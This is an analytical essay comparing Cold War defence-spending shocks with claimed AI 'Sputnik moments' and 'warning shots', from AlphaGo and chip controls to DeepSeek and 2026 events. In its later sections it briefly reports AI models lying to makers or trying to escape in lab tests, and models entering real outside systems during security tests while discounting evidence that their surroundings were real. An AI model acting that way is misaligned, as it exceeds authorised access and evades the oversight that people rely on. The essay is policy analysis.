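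Defence outlays more than tripled between FY1949 and FY1952, but more than 98 per cent of the increase came after the Korean War began. Outlays rose by only $574 million in FY1950, the year of the Soviet atomic test, and by another $32.4 billion over the next two years. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to the test. Some of the later spending could in principle have come from decisions made before the war, since outlays follow appropriations slowly, but Truman was holding the budget down between the test and the war.

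Measuring from the fiscal year in which each event happened makes the problem worse, because both happened in FY1950. The Soviet test came in its second month and the invasion of South Korea in its last week. The increase is therefore 285 per cent for both, and no statistical method can separate their effects using these annual figures.

The Vietnam War caused most of the 30 per cent increase that followed the Chinese test. The ICBM test and Sputnik share a row because annual figures cannot separate their effects, although officials reacted to them very differently.

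The Sputnik row is also hard to interpret without an estimate of what spending would have been without the launch. In November 1956, almost a year before Sputnik, Business Week reported that Pentagon officials expected spending to rise by at least $1 billion a year for three years. Between FY1957 and FY1960, defence outlays rose by an average of $0.9 billion a year. The Pentagon had tightened its plans in the summer of 1957, so Sputnik may have preserved an increase that was at risk, but total spending ended up close to the 1956 forecast.

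### What people expected the government to spend

Ramey's estimates separate the Soviet test from the Korean War better than the annual figures do, because they are quarterly and measure expected spending instead of payments. Ramey used Business Week and daily newspapers to estimate how much foreign events changed the defence spending the public expected over the coming years, and discounted later years at the interest rate. In the spring of 1950, for example, the press expected about $2 billion a year in arms for allies over four years, which comes to $7.7 billion after discounting.

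| Quarter | Main news | Change in expected spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1949 | Soviet test; lower budget ceiling | −2.0 |
| April to June 1950 | Arms for allies | +7.7 |
| July to September 1950 | Korean War | +179.4 |
| October to December 1950 | China enters the war | +124.0 |
| July to September 1953 | Korean truce; Soviet thermonuclear test | −11.7 |

Ramey counts news from the last week or two of a quarter in the next one, so Truman's announcement of the Soviet test on 23 September 1949 falls in the fourth quarter. Expected spending fell in that quarter. On 1 October, Business Week wrote that the Soviet bomb "does change things" and that Truman might stop resisting a larger air force. By Christmas the magazine was reporting a $13 billion ceiling and less fear of an early war.

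Truman had set the lower ceiling for other reasons, so the negative figure does not mean that the Soviet test reduced spending. The Korean figure depends partly on Ramey's assumption that the public expected the increase to last ten years, and she says that the whole series involved many judgement calls. But even the forecast for FY1951 alone nearly doubled in the summer of 1950, from $15 billion to an average of $28.7 billion.

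The magazines are also evidence of what Truman would have spent without the Korean War. From April 1950 Business Week predicted higher defence spending, and by 27 May it expected actual payments to rise by "a billion or two" in 1952. That fits the modest increase of about $3 billion a year that officials were considering. It also counts against the strictest version of the Korean explanation, which holds that there was no move towards higher spending before June.

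### When budgets jump

Political scientists have also studied sudden budget changes in general, rather than the effects of a particular shock. In *Policy Punctuations*, Jones, Baumgartner and True (1998) tracked the money that Congress authorized in each category of federal spending from FY1947 to FY1995. They found that budgets usually changed little from year to year, but that enormous changes were more common than in a bell curve. They argued that elections, public opinion and economic growth did not explain the pattern.

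According to *Explaining Punctuations*, which applies a similar approach to federal spending from 1947 to 2009, the 1998 study counted a rise of 20 per cent or a fall of 15 per cent as a jump. Defence outlays crossed those lines four times between FY1949 and FY1969, always upwards:

- 44 per cent in FY1949
- 72 per cent in FY1951
- 96 per cent in FY1952
- 23 per cent in FY1967, which is borderline after inflation

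This is a rough use of their method, since they studied authorized money and adjusted it for inflation. But authorized money would not show a large increase after Sputnik either, because Eisenhower's request for FY1959 was only about 7 per cent above what Congress had voted for FY1958.

Korea accounts for two of the jumps and Vietnam for another. The earliest, a 44 per cent rise in FY1949, came before the Soviet atomic test, which took place two months after that fiscal year ended. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Truman responded to the war scare that spring by asking for a new draft and over $3 billion more for defence. Part of the rise was a rebound from the low point of demobilisation. Still, a political crisis that revealed no new weapon preceded a larger rise than any weapons test did on its own.

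These events are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that Soviet and Chinese technical successes mostly affected which weapons the United States bought, while wars and threats of war affected how much it spent in total.

### Richardson's equation

Another group of studies asks whether American spending followed Soviet spending year after year, with no special role for shocks. Most of them start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and tried to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equation for one country as follows:

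change in A's arms = (k × B's arms) − (a × A's arms) + g

The number k measures how strongly A reacts to its rival, and a measures "fatigue", or how much A's existing arms discourage it from adding more. The last term, g, stands for grievances that would make A arm even against a harmless neighbour. B has an equation of the same form with its own three numbers.

Suppose that A spends $20 billion a year and B spends $30 billion, with k at 0.3, a at 0.2 and g at $1 billion. A then adds $9 billion in response to B's spending, subtracts $4 billion because of fatigue, and adds $1 billion out of grievance, so its spending rises by $6 billion. Spending in both countries eventually levels off if fatigue is strong enough on both sides, but it keeps rising if their reactions to each other are stronger than their fatigue.

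Richardson thought that the growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914 supported his model, but quite different models predict the same growth. Suppose two countries both start at $100 billion and raise spending by 8 per cent a year because their arms industries have political influence. Each year's increase equals exactly 8 per cent of the rival's budget, so a statistician could conclude that they were in an arms race even though neither was reacting to the other. Smith adds that both might instead be responding to a third country.

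The Cold War figures are worse than those in this example. There are only 13 American fiscal years from FY1949 to FY1961, and the Korean War dominates them. The Soviet figures are estimates, and the result can depend on the exchange rate used to convert roubles into dollars. The American fiscal year also straddled two Soviet budget years. FY1951, when American outlays rose by 72 per cent, covered half of 1950 and half of 1951, and Soviet spending was rising in both years, so annual totals cannot show which country raised spending first.

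The standard model is also poorly suited to these shocks because it measures arms by spending. The Soviet atomic test revealed a capability that Moscow had been funding since the war, but it did not by itself raise Soviet spending. The test could only appear in the model as a sudden change in how strongly Americans reacted to a given amount of Soviet spending, and the model assumes that the strength of that reaction stays fixed.

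### Did Washington follow Moscow?

Many officials were sure that each side copied the other. General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1974 that "Any increase in any kind of strategic weapon stimulates the Soviets to emulation" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) complains that this idea goes largely unchallenged because few people discuss the history carefully. Critics of new American weapons have used the idea since the early 1960s, and the institute is arguing against them, so both have a stake in the debate.

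The early statistical results favoured the sceptics. *Arms Race Modeling* tested whether one side's past spending helped to predict the other's in 12 pairs of countries or alliances that people commonly describe as arms races. It found that spending was independent in most pairs. A research summary on Grantome, a grant database, describes the lack of hard evidence for a superpower reaction as surprising.

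Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, thought researchers had been using the wrong measure of Soviet military spending, because American officials could not see the Soviet budget and could react only to an estimate of it. They modelled the steps by which the US government sets its defence budget, using a new estimate of Soviet spending and data on American public opinion. They found that Washington reacted to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction explained a very substantial part of the increases in US defence spending after 1978.

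This explains the missile gap well, when Americans responded to Soviet missiles that existed mainly in forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the 1980s buildup than it seems. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 fell in the middle of the period, as the Korean War did in the earlier period, and it too could have made the public and Congress more willing to spend on defence. Defence outlays rose from 4.6 per cent of GDP in FY1978 to 6.0 per cent in FY1986, a much smaller change than in the early 1950s.

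McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, offered another reason why simple tests find so little. They argued that each government forecasts what the other will do and adjusts in advance. If Washington expects a Soviet increase next year and raises its own budget now, a test that looks for a delayed American response will miss it. The idea is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a lack of visible reaction can be taken as support for it.

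The researchers tested this with a model that predicts four series together from their past values: American military spending, Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and American national output. They then introduced artificial shocks and traced their effects. Military spending on both sides rose and fell in cycles, which were shorter for the United States, and the rivalry as a whole remained stable.

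That finding fits Sputnik fairly well, since the response was loud but total spending hardly departed from its trend. It fits Korea badly, because defence spending was 4.9 per cent of GDP in FY1950 and still 9.0 per cent in FY1960, seven years after the fighting stopped. A model based on a stable rivalry may describe the years after such a change better than the change itself.

Smith's 2020 survey found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan had looked like the best example from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down around the time both openly became nuclear powers. Smith also warns that the model is vague enough for researchers to adjust it until they get the answer they expected. The statistics therefore cannot show that the United States ignored Soviet spending, but they give little support to the claim that it matched the Soviets step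 by step.

### Streetcars

The charge of "pretext" depends on whether another event would have had the same effect, and no regression can show that. McGeorge Bundy's remark that "Pleikus are streetcars" is the classic statement of the view that triggers are replaceable. He had a good case about Vietnam, where Communist forces attacked an American air base at Bien Hoa on 1 November 1964, a hotel housing American officers in Saigon on 24 December, and Pleiku on 7 February 1965. Three days later they killed 23 Americans at Qui Nhon.

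On average, an attack came about once a month. If attacks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three months is about 95 per cent. Without Pleiku, someone who wanted to bomb North Vietnam would probably have had another attack to cite within a few months. But Johnson had not retaliated for the first two attacks, one of which came two days before an election, so even here the timing of an attack made some difference.

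Richard Ned Lebow argues that some triggers are much harder to replace. His chapter in Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), a book about the First World War and the end of the Cold War, takes as its main example the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914. The assassination enraged the leaders of Austria-Hungary and also removed the archduke, who had argued against war with Serbia. Another Balkan crisis would not have done both. German generals also feared that Russia would be too strong to fight by about 1917, so a suitable trigger had to come before then. William Thompson, in the same book, puts more weight on the rivalries that had made it so easy for a war to start in Europe.

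Lebow's argument suggests asking what kind of event could have served as a trigger and how long a policy's advocates could have waited for one. On both counts, the Chinese bomb was a replaceable trigger for American missile defence. The missile defences around Moscow could have justified an American system just as well, and the Army had already waited years for one.

The Soviet atomic test was a replaceable trigger for expanding the plants that made fissile material, since the proposal to expand them had reached Truman before the test. It was less replaceable for the hydrogen bomb, whose timing depended on when the Soviets tested.

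Sputnik falls somewhere between the two views. The Soviets launched a second satellite within a month and had a larger one in preparation, so another launch could easily have taken the place of the first. But a later Soviet launch would have caused much less alarm if an American satellite had already been in orbit, and a Vanguard satellite reached orbit in March 1958. A replacement for Sputnik therefore had to come within about five months of the original launch.

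Korea fits Lebow's view best, as Jervis's account of the war also implies. Truman abandoned his budget ceiling only after a Soviet ally had openly invaded South Korea and American soldiers were fighting and losing. Such a war occurred once in the 15 years from 1945 to 1960. At that rate, the chance of another within three years was about 18 per cent. One event is a very poor basis for a rate, but even at twice that rate the chance would have been only about one in three.

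## Claims that one AI event could change the race

Surprising AI news is more common than wars like the one in Korea, and since 2016 people have called several pieces of it a "Sputnik moment", meaning that a rival's advance will frighten a country or a company into racing harder. Other writers look for an event with the opposite effect, a "warning shot" that is harmful or alarming but short of catastrophe, and that might move people to act against the danger. Both claims are about racing dynamics, the way each competitor's effort, speed and caution respond to what it believes the others are doing.

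### Sputnik moments, warning shots and shrugs

The best-known Sputnik claim concerns AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017. In *Excerpt*, a passage from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee writes that these victories became China's Sputnik moment. More than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the first match, and the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 less than two months after the second. Kai-Fu Lee runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing and had some interest in describing a national awakening. He also takes the simple view that the original Sputnik set off everything that followed.

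The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* makes the same claim about the 2016 match. In its account, China learned from AlphaGo that AI would be critical to economic and military power, and that China was behind the West. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen reversed the comparison by calling a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

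People who hope for a warning shot think the worst dangers of AI will seem like science fiction until there is a serious incident. Their favourite precedent is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which led to two international treaties within five months. Sputnik is a poor precedent for them because the United States responded to it by building more missiles.

Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that any warning shot will be enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that around 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025 AIs had done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each incident was mild enough to explain away, and the next one no longer seemed new.

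The sceptics also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would not reveal itself with a clumsy first attempt, so the disaster would come from a weaker system. Companies could then argue that the remedy was a smarter AI. The sceptics cite Covid as a warning that went largely unheeded. Nobody knows whether the virus leaked from a laboratory. One might have expected the possibility alone to end the riskiest virus research, yet most of it was still going on in 2025.

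Even so, they accept that an event could change the race if people were ready for it. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials had wanted to invade before the attacks, and the invasion had little to do with the attackers. Gibbs would call the attacks a pretext of convenience. The invasion is a slightly odd model for people who want better decisions, but it fits their advice to prepare now rather than wait.

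### Racing against nobody

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, worries that a country may race against a rival that is not racing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, makes this argument. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg and other analysts at RAND believed in the missile gap, and in 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs to America's forty or so. Both efforts produced terrible weapons sooner, and some participants came to regret their part bitterly.

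The article accepts that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942, but argues that governments should find out what a rival is doing before rushing to compete, and should distrust alarmists. It argues that such mistakes are especially likely with AI because software is harder to inspect than missiles, and cites the engineer Missy Cummings's point that an adversary can fake an AI advance fairly easily. Khrushchev similarly exaggerated Soviet missile capabilities.

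Belfield's missile case is weaker than it looks. The United States gave Atlas top priority two years before Sputnik, and by then the Soviet Union was already building an ICBM. The Americans correctly believed they had a rival but overestimated how many missiles it would deploy, so the mistake explains the size of the Kennedy buildup better than the arrival of ICBMs. Better intelligence would not have been enough to prevent the buildup, since McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen after satellites had exposed the error.

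The wartime atomic bomb is a better case, because the rival had no serious programme. When the article described talk of an "AI gap" as overheated in 2022, the United States and its allies led in chips, talent and the most influential research. Chinese models have come much closer since then, and it would now be hard to argue that China is not competing. But a public breakthrough by a Chinese company would not show whether the Chinese government is sprinting towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

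*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long one in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a quick and open race might be safer. She thinks a public demonstration could calm a rival as well as frighten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller adds that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon was possible.

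### China before and after AlphaGo

The Chinese government had an AI policy eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In July 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to bring the internet into the rest of the economy, and AI was the last of its eleven headings. DigiChina's translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan*, shows that the government already wanted computing centres for very large-scale deep learning and a few Chinese companies that would lead the world in AI. Most of the AI section, though, was about products such as smart appliances, cars and robots.

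| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | AI is one of eleven headings in "Internet Plus" |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
| August 2016 | Government launches 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | Experts start work on an AI strategy to 2030 |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in his annual report for the first time |
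| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council issues the national AI plan |

The match against Ke Jie did not start the national plan. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that the science ministry had commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, and that the experts met on 1 September 2016, almost nine months before the match. The Wilson Center (2017) dates the premier's first mention to March 2017, also before the match. At most, the match helped publicise a plan that was nearly finished.

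The match against Lee Sedol is harder to judge. The three-year plan came two months later, in May 2016, but CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, begins by saying that officials wrote the plan to carry out existing policy, which was the 2015 programme. That spring, *弱人工智能+"时代来了* (2016), in a Chinese science magazine, reported that ministries were hurrying to draft the plan. This is consistent with officials starting before the match and speeding up afterwards, or with a quick start in March.

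Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the national plan of July 2017. It lists the earlier plans and adds that cities and companies were making their own. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* suggests that officials already knew AI was a priority. The national plan itself (DigiChina, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017) names the earlier three-year plan among its foundations.

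But Ding also reports that two professors who advised on the national plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider at once. They were close to the decision, and their account fits the dates, since the new strategy was under way less than six months after the first match. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) points out that AI was missing from the list of megaprojects in August 2016, five months after Lee Sedol lost. But ministries bargain over such lists for a long time, and this one may have been mostly settled by March. Adding AI as a sixteenth project half a year after the August list looks like a change of mind.

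The Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* names three reports on AI, which the Obama administration published in late 2016, as another possible trigger besides AlphaGo. The Chinese experts had already met by then, so the reports did not start the plan either. But they showed that the United States was taking AI seriously, so they could probably have substituted for AlphaGo.

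China's science ministry also had its own reasons for wanting a national plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a ministry losing influence that used AI to stay relevant, and notes that the plan gave it a new office. The private boom had also begun earlier. By Ding's figures, more Chinese AI companies started up between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years together. The first match therefore most likely hastened AI's rise from the eleventh item in an internet programme to a national goal with its own plan, perhaps by a year or two.

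### Chip controls before ChatGPT

The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. ChatGPT's release, the most famous AI event of the decade, therefore could not have prompted the restrictions, which may be the most important American move in the race.

The controls also had earlier origins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), traces the new rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment to a review that the bureau's head had described to Congress in July. Some of the restrictions had started earlier with individual companies, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first public word of limits on the chip designers Nvidia and AMD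 to 1 September. That same month, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

The announcement of the American controls quotes an official who cites the goal of China's 2017 plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030. If AlphaGo, a British-made program with an American owner, hastened that plan, it frightened Chinese officials into declaring a goal that American officials later cited against them. The connection is real but rather weak, because the controls were also about supercomputers, weapons and surveillance, which would have worried Washington even without a Chinese AI plan.

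Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the new rules cut one threshold for computing power by two-thirds and covered 43 more countries. The paper gives mostly technical reasons for the change. Nvidia had designed new chips that fell just within the old limits, and buyers could evade the rules by going through third countries. A Huawei phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip had drawn attention weeks earlier, but the Dutch government had already agreed in March to restrict more chipmaking machines.

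In China, the 2022 export controls were themselves a shock. Companies stockpiled chips, and Chinese manufacturers found ways to make better ones with older machines. But the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015 had already called for breakthroughs in core chips, so the controls made an existing goal more urgent.

ChatGPT had more influence on regulation. After its release, lawmakers added tougher rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed 19 months earlier, in April 2021. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 that might not have happened without ChatGPT, and it produced a non-binding declaration.

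### DeepSeek and the spending plans

The reaction to two DeepSeek models is the closest parallel in AI to the contrast between the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik. On 26 December 2024 the company released V3 and reported that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million, very little by American standards. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded on American iPhones. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value. The cost figure had been public for a month, but many investors noticed it only after the app became popular.

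The big American spending plans predated the panic. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current fiscal year. On 21 January President Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and an Abu Dhabi investment fund promised $500 billion over four years. The Information had reported on an earlier version of Stargate in March 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's partner. On 24 January Meta said it would spend between $60 billion and $65 billion in 2025.

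Investors had sold Nvidia because cheap models seemed to need fewer chips. If they were right, the companies should have cut their spending plans, but none did. Meta kept its spending figure that week and raised it in April. On 4 February, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced $75 billion for 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024. Two days later, Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it.

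These increases were probably not a reaction to DeepSeek, as they would have been in a true Sputnik moment. Companies do not usually settle a $100 billion budget in ten days, and Amazon had said the previous autumn that its spending would rise in 2025. All three companies raised their figures again during the year, to between $70 billion and $72 billion for Meta, over $90 billion for Alphabet and about $125 billion for Amazon. They mostly cited demand from customers and from their own products.

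Trump had also ordered an AI action plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell and he called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July.

Stargate was at first mostly a promise to invest, and critics doubted that its backers had the money. Like NSC-68, it proposed a buildup before the funding was in place, but unlike NSC-68, it stated a cost. By September 2025 OpenAI said that planned sites accounted for more than $400 billion of the promised investment, though most of that had not yet been spent.

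### The government steps in, June 2026

In June 2026 a Trump executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

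The idea of early access was not new. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests, though Trump revoked the order on returning to office. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute examine major new models before release. Export controls were older, and the announcement of the 2022 chip rules cited a 2018 law. In June 2026 the government went well beyond requesting access and used such powers to take American models off the market.

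The reason is harder to establish. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose details of the Trump administration's AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### The incidents and the resignations

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company reported that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it judged their behaviour misaligned. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

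The incidents were serious warnings by the sceptics' standards, because they happened outside the laboratory and involved three large companies. On 14 September, five days after Anthropic's last disclosure, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". The companies did more. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its employees, and in November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors. The incidents probably contributed to these steps, but outside testing was already normal, and California had required developers to report safety incidents since January.

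Two resignations drew attention in the same months. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention after Coxon's departure. Similar resignations had come before. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left a year later and publicly criticized the company's priorities.

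On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passed each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the proposal would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that the measure was easy to game.

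The resignations may have encouraged the proposal, but internal test results are a competing explanation. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) had reported a week earlier that both companies held much stronger models that were proving hard to control in internal tests. People who had seen those results already had reason for alarm. The idea was also not new. Thousands of people had signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023, and both companies had adopted policies with danger thresholds that year.

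The proposal has not been put into effect so far, and AI development has not slowed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The table applies the four questions to each event. The last column also covers the fourth question, whether people were responding to the event or using it to pursue what they already wanted.

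| Event | In place before | What changed afterwards | Substitute likely? | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AI section in "Internet Plus" | National strategy begun within six months | Yes, within a year or two | Accelerant; also useful to the science ministry |
| AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, May 2017 | Strategy in preparation | National plan published | Hardly needed | Publicity |
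| US chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese goal of making its own advanced chips | Stockpiling; more urgent work on chips | Yes, tighter controls were coming | Accelerant in China |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Chip controls; draft EU AI Act | Tougher rules for general-purpose models | Yes, from a rival company | Accelerant for regulation |
| DeepSeek market shock, January 2025 | Company budgets; Stargate; order for an action plan | No cuts in spending | Yes | Mostly an argument for existing plans |
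| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary testing since 2024 | Access up to 30 days before release | Yes | Extended an existing practice |
| Withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | Export-control powers | Models off the market for 19 days | Unclear | Cause of a short halt |
| Test incidents disclosed, summer 2026 | Outside testing; state reporting law | Closer access for outside assessors | Yes | Accelerant at most |
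| Resignations, autumn 2026 | Earlier resignations; danger thresholds | Public attention; a proposal for limits | Yes | Accelerant at most |

### One president, several firms

The comparison with the Cold War works best for existing plans. Before nearly every event in the table, someone had drafted or begun the policy or program that people later credited to the shock, as the Air Force had with Atlas.

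The Cold War comparison is much weaker for spending. In the spring of 1950 President Truman was holding the defence budget at about $13 billion, and it more than tripled after he changed his mind. Nobody has comparable control over AI spending. In early 2025 Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend roughly $320 billion, or about 1 per cent of the American economy. The Manhattan Project accounted for 0.4 per cent in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some of the companies' money went on warehouses and ordinary computing, but their spending was already on the scale of a national crash programme, and it began without a shock like the Soviet atomic test or the Korean War.

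A new scare about China would therefore have less held-back spending to release than the Korean War did. The companies were already spending heavily, and chips, electricity and investors' patience limited how much faster they could go. To slow the race, a warning shot would have to persuade several firms at once, each fearing that the others might carry on, or persuade their investors or a government. DeepSeek frightened investors badly for a day, but the firms kept building.

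AI news also arrives about every month, which makes the streetcar argument stronger than it was for Soviet weapons tests. If DeepSeek had stayed obscure, another cheap and capable model would probably have caused a similar fright before long. A good warning shot may be harder to replace, because it has to be bad enough to frighten people and clearly caused by AI, and each mild incident makes the next one less surprising.

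The incidents of 2026 also differ from the Soviet test and Sputnik because the companies learned about their own products, not about another country's weapons. Truman never had to worry that his bombs would act on their own, so the early Cold War offers little evidence of how people respond when their own technology alarms them. Chernobyl is a closer comparison, since the Soviet Union signed the treaties that followed its own accident.

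### Plans that wait for a trigger

An event can matter even if the plans it advances predate it. NSC-68 had no funding until North Korea invaded the South, and events can do the most for plans that are ready but lack a trigger. Treaties followed Chernobyl quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and members, including the Soviet Union, to draft them.

Some existing AI policy proposals would limit AI development, and others would accelerate it. In November 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. The same event could build support for either kind of proposal. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, some senators might want to negotiate limits with China, while others might want the United States to build AGI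 first.

An event is most likely to matter where one person or office can make the decision. The claim that a single event could change the race is therefore more believable for government control than for company spending. In June 2026, one department used its existing powers to take two leading models off the market, which no single investor could have done.

Trump is the obvious person to watch. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His position is a little like that of Truman in May 1950, who was holding down a budget that much of his own government wanted to raise. But Trump would need China's agreement to any limits that did not leave the United States behind, whereas Truman could approve American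 rearmament without asking Stalin.
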